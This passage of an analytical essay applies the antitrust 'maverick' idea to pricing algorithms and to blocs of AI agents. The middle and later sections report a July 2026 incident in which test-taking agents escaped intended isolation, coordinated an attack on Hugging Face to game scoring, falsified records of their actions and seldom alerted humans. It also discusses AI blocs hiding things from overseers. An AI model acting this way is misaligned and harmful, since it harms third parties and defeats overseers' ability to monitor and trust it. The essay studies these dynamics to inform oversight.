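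Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that a firm with faster pricing can commit to a pricing rule that makes a high price its rival's best choice, even if the rival cares only about short-run profit. Buyers can end up worse off than under collusion. If rivals respond within minutes, an impatient firm gains almost nothing by undercutting them, so its impatience no longer protects buyers.

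The German petrol data don't fit this prediction well, since margins in two-station markets stayed the same when only one station adopted the software. Petrol stations often change their prices several times a day anyway, as Harrington notes, so the software may have given adopters little advantage in speed. The prediction is more plausible for online shops, where one seller may update its prices every hour and another once a week.

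Updating prices at different times does not by itself raise them. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simple learning programs that updated this way hardly coordinated. They had no memory of past prices, so they could not respond to a rival's cut as Brown and MacKay's fast firm does.

### Which differences matter in a merger

The most promising algorithmic maverick is a seller that gains from undercutting its rivals before they can respond. Replacing one of two patient sellers with an impatient one lowered prices with both models that Keppo and colleagues tested, though not to the competitive level. Limited information about rivals' prices also weakened coordination. A different supplier or a smaller model did not reliably weaken it, and lower costs had only a modest effect when the sellers were very patient. Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage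 firms to use a variety of algorithms. That advice is too broad, because a market with one very fast algorithm also has variety but may have higher prices.

A competition authority could test a claim that the target's pricing algorithm is a maverick by obtaining both merging firms' software and simulating the market twice, once with the target's program and once with the buyer's program replacing it. In Lee's experiment, replacing the two DeepSeek sellers with Claude in the market that mixed the two models would raise the average price from 1.56 to 1.91. The authority would need a good estimate of real demand, and would have to add the unilateral effect of one owner controlling both firms' prices.

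It would also have to ask how easily the buyer could change the target's software. In the experiments with patient and impatient sellers, the two types differed only in their written instructions. If a buyer promised to keep the target's pricing program but could rewrite its instructions, give it more data about rivals or make it respond faster, the program could stop being a maverick as soon as the merger closed.

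## Whether one AI agent would disrupt a bloc of AI agents

A bloc of AI agents is a group that acts together to get better terms from outsiders or gain power over them. It could keep prices high, as pricing programs sometimes do. It could also withhold work, demand more computing power or hide something from the people in charge. Suppose a company has five AI agents write its software and check one another's code. If all five leave the same security hole unreported, they keep access to systems that the company never meant to open to them. The maverick test is whether any of the five would do better by reporting the hole, and whether that would end the arrangement.

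### The incentive constraint for an AI agent

The terms of the incentive constraint carry over fairly easily. G, the profit from coordinating, becomes one agent's share of the joint result. An agent can deviate by making a separate deal with humans, such as one to do the work the others are holding back, or by disclosing what the bloc is doing. The others can punish it by withholding information, help or computing power. The discount factor δ has to include the chance that the agent will still be running next period.

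The argument so far is by analogy. The best evidence about real agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Term | In a bloc of AI agents (argument) | In July 2026 (observed) |
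|---|---|---|
| Aim of the bloc | Resources, access or concealment | Passing scores on tests that many agents could not pass honestly |
| G | One agent's share of the joint result | A better chance of passing its own test |
| Deviation | A separate deal with humans, or disclosure | No known case of either |
| Punishment | Loss of help, information or computing power | Pressure on reluctant agents, but no known punishment |
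| δ | Patience, and the chance of still running | Agents near the end of their runs took risks for the group |

The last row doesn't fit the theory well. Like a failing firm, an agent that is about to stop running should be the most tempted to break away. In July, coordinating agents instead recruited such agents for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tests. The recruits had little left to gain for themselves, so they gave up little by helping the group. For the same reason, a modest offer from a human might have persuaded them to break away, but nobody was making such offers.

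### An agent with different aims

Having different goals from the rest of the bloc is not enough to make an agent a maverick that refuses to cooperate. Two agents with unrelated goals can both use more computing power, so both may gain by obtaining it together and dividing it. An agent would refuse only if it disliked the joint result or the way the bloc achieves it.

The three-seller market shows roughly how strong the dislike must be. Three agents have equal shares, a cost of 4 and a δ of 0.8. Cooperating earns each of them 200 per period, worth 1,000 today, while undercutting is worth 600. If one agent dislikes cooperating as much as losing 80 per period, cooperating is also worth only 600 to it, and any stronger dislike makes it refuse. But the other two can offer it as much as 60 per cent of the market, and it then refuses only if its dislike is equivalent to losing more than 240 per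 period. An agent that will not deceive people for any reward would refuse every offer.

Such an agent may be hard to bribe but easy to change. Its developer can retrain it, and whoever writes its instructions can rewrite them. Other agents may also be able to persuade it, since a new set of notes changed a language model's prices in one of the pricing experiments. Carlton's doubt about firms whose managers merely like competing applies even more strongly to an agent whose preferences are set by a few lines of text.

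### An agent that improves faster than the others

An agent may also refuse to cooperate because it does better alone. Under the earlier formula, the further an agent's cost falls below its rivals' cost of 4, the larger the market share it needs to keep cooperating. An agent with a third of the market stops cooperating once its cost falls below 2.8.

| Cost | Share it needs (per cent) | Profit per period from a third of the coordinated market | Profit per period in a price war |
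|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 33 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 267 | 200 |
| 1 | 47 | 300 | 300 |
| 0 | 52 | 333 | 400 |

If the agent's cost fell by 10 per cent each period, it would drop below 2.8 on the fourth fall. The agent might stop cooperating earlier if it expected further falls, because each reduction of 1 adds 100 to its profit in a price war but only 33 to its profit from cooperating. Below a cost of 1, it earns more in a price war than from its third of the coordinated market, so the threat of competition no longer deters it. Its incentive to stop cooperating depends on its lead over the others. If all three agents improved equally fast, each would still need only 20 per cent.

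The bloc can respond by giving the fast-improving agent a larger share. The other two can offer it up to 60 per cent, which is more than it needs to stay in the bloc even if its cost falls to zero. The agent would then become the bloc's leader, and buyers would go on paying 10. If δ is 0.75, however, the others can offer at most 50 per cent, and no division keeps the agent in the bloc once its cost falls below 1.

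The July incident offers a rough parallel. One agent joined the agents' message board with much more of its budget left than the agent that had set it up, and became a leading coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its advantage was time, not skill or low cost. It also believed it had already spoiled its own chance of passing and needed a discovery that it had not made alone. An agent in that position has good reason to lead a group, while one that could get everything it wanted alone would have less reason to stay.

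These calculations also assume that one agent can take over all the work immediately. That is more plausible for software than for a petrol station, since an operator can run more copies of the agent, but the copies need computers. If the bloc controls the computers, the agent can't expand without the bloc's consent. If humans control them, those humans decide how much of a threat the agent is to the bloc.

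### How many refusals it takes

An agent may have every reason to refuse and still make no difference. If a bloc has n members and its plan needs m of them, stopping the plan takes n − m + 1 refusals. For example, a plan that needs 100 of 700 agents can still go ahead if 600 refuse.

For the five agents that share a secret, m equals n, because any one of them can reveal it. A small agent can do this as well as a large one if it has evidence and someone in authority will listen. When a bloc holds back work, the defector has to be able to do a good part of that work itself, just as the small seller needed capacity for more than 50 units. When a bloc takes direct action, such as breaking into a computer system, abstaining usually achieves nothing, so the agent has to warn somebody or withhold something the others can't replace.

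### What the agents outside the attack did

In the OpenAI test, each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

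About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the message board when the attack began and had been there for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, so at most about 50 stayed out. Some of the remaining agents had stopped running before the attack began. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious. Another took part but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

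About 700 agents continued the attack without the one that declined. Northwest could take passengers from airlines that raised their fares, but this agent had no similar way to put pressure on the others. Even an agent with an important discovery was probably replaceable. Other agents had begun using a different message board about five hours before the main one started, and several agents found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before one of them published a version that spread.

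Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. They included all eleven agents that an automated analysis had rated the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but so many agents had stopped together that the fall does not show that losing one coordinator would have been enough. The attack had also produced little that was useful for cheating.

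Disclosure might have worked much better. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, so a warning from an agent early on 11 July might have shortened the attack by up to two days. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, or that they had no way to report the problem, though they did not look for one. Others raised their concerns with the agents responsible by posting on the message board.

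This finding depends on the reliability of the search. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. The data also omitted a small part of the agents' activity. The search could have missed a few attempts to alert somebody, but it would probably have found such attempts if they had been common.

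One refusal did change what another agent did. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had first found a way into Hugging Face. Its veto stopped one email while the attack went on, and worked only because the other agent chose to honour it. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. A maverick firm's refusal doesn't depend on other firms choosing to honour it, because it makes the joint plan fail or become unprofitable.

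### Why so few agents broke ranks

The agents had their own reasons to join. METR used software to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about how OpenAI scored the test, or access to the scoring system, while 21 mentioned helping the other agents or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

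Members of a bloc compare cooperation with what they believe they could get alone, and the agents also seem to have greatly underestimated this. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they developed a universal cheat within four hours. They did not rely on it because they thought the scoring system would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. The investigators understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the answer.

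Many agents took risks for the group that could only harm their own chances, so self-interest doesn't fully explain their behavior. One agent had promised to run a risky experiment for the group but tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had already lost its chance of passing and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have agreed. At least one agent did put its own score first, removing its experiment shortly before finishing because the risk seemed too great. METR noticed no free-riding, in which agents use the group's discoveries without contributing. Because a member may stay even when it would gain by leaving, a bloc of this kind is harder to break than the incentive constraint alone would lead one to expect.

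About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, which can greatly reduce the chance of finding a maverick among them. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a human. The chance that none would do so is 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about six in a million. If the agents were so alike that they all made the same choice, that chance would be 99 per cent. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they have different tasks and read different messages. The agent that declined may well have been another copy of the model that joined in hundreds of times. If so, its refusal came from its circumstances or from chance.

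Shared training can have a similar effect even on agents that are not copies. One researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though the investigators did not examine whether this caused the behaviour in July. New agents can also join a bloc before they form their own view. Agents that found the message board during the attack joined very quickly, and the agent that set up the board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task. A bloc might also exclude dissenters by cutting off their access to shared tools, but nobody seems to have observed this.

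### Drexler's argument for diversity

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion by choosing which AI systems work together and how. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) first set out the argument, and his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates it. He considers systems far more capable than humans whose answers nobody can fully trust. Several propose answers to a question, and others with different training, information and goals check those answers for errors or deception. Any one of these critics might expose a false answer, so a conspiracy has to include all of them. Drexler lists six conditions that affect whether a conspiracy can do this.

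| Collusion is robust with | Collusion is fragile with | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | About 1,200 agents |
| Partial collusion sufficient | Every agent needed | Partial collusion sufficient |
| Similar agents | Diverse agents | Mostly copies of one model |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Isolation intended, but free in practice |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't easily see | Several days of visible messages |
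| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Much shared knowledge |

The July incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler, since five of his six conditions favoured the agents. It does show that having many agents gives little protection when a plan can go ahead without most of them. It also casts doubt on how easily people can restrict communication, because OpenAI had tried to do so. The second condition is decisive for a maverick, and the critics Drexler proposes are designed to meet it, since each can expose a false answer without help.

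The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable AI systems would cooperate against humans even if they were hostile to each other. They might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, and they could hide messages in ordinary text. They could also agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of all their goals, and check its code for cheating. Humans couldn't join such an agreement because they couldn't verify the code.

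These claims concern systems that don't yet exist, and the essay treats them as unnecessary. Its main argument is about bargaining. In its example, a tribe offers to help one of two colonial powers against the other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Both powers soon learn of the offer, and they agree on a division of the territory that suits them both better. Similarly, a bloc could outbid any separate deal that humans offered to one of its members.

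Whether one AI agent would disrupt a bloc depends on how many members are offered a reward for defecting. Suppose five agents equally share a gain of 100 by keeping a secret. If humans offer one agent 30 to reveal it, the other four, who would lose a total of 80, can easily keep that agent quiet by giving it a little over 10 on top of its share of 20. If humans instead promise 30 to whichever agent comes forward first, the bloc has to give all five agents at least 30 each. That takes 150, which is more than the secret is worth, while humans would have to give the reward only once. The offer works only if the agents believe that humans will keep the promise, and an agent may reasonably fear that its developer will retrain it after learning what it has done.

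A reader of the essay objects that agents whose aims partly match human aims would form a rival coalition centred on humans. This is possible, but someone has to build such agents before the bloc forms, and they must be able to recognise one another. Buying models from several suppliers is unlikely to be enough, since different companies' models colluded about as much as identical ones in one pricing experiment. Drexler's proposal is stronger because it also gives the critics different roles and information. Researchers could settle more of this disagreement by rewarding one critic for exposing a false answer that the other systems gained from, letting those systems try to win the critic over, and varying how much they could all communicate.

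### Whether humans would gain

An agent that breaks with its bloc for its own benefit can still help people. If it reveals a hidden security hole in return for more computing time, the company can close the hole whatever the agent's motive. The benefit lasts because the other agents can't take back the information.

A separate deal is less reliable. Suppose the fast-improving agent's cost has fallen to 1 and it leaves the bloc. It charges just under 4, so buyers pay about 400 per period instead of 1,000, and the agent keeps about 300 of that as profit. If the other two agents shut down because they have no customers, it can raise the price to 10 and earn 900, and buyers pay 1,000 again. Buyers keep their savings only while the other agents could return, so people who rely on such an agent should keep some of its rivals running, even if those rivals cost more.

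Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, offers a more hopeful view of rivalry between powerful systems. The paper applies economic ideas about competition between jurisdictions, a ruler's stake in what its subjects produce, and trade on credit. In its simple model, a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as it can refrains from taking everything, under conditions Thompson calls surprisingly weak. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it still allows for a system that takes nearly everything.

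A maverick can also do harm by disrupting coordination that protects people. In July, the veto on emailing the dataset's owner held because an agent followed a rule the group had developed. An agent that ignored the veto would also have disrupted the bloc, but by sending a deceptive email to a person outside it.
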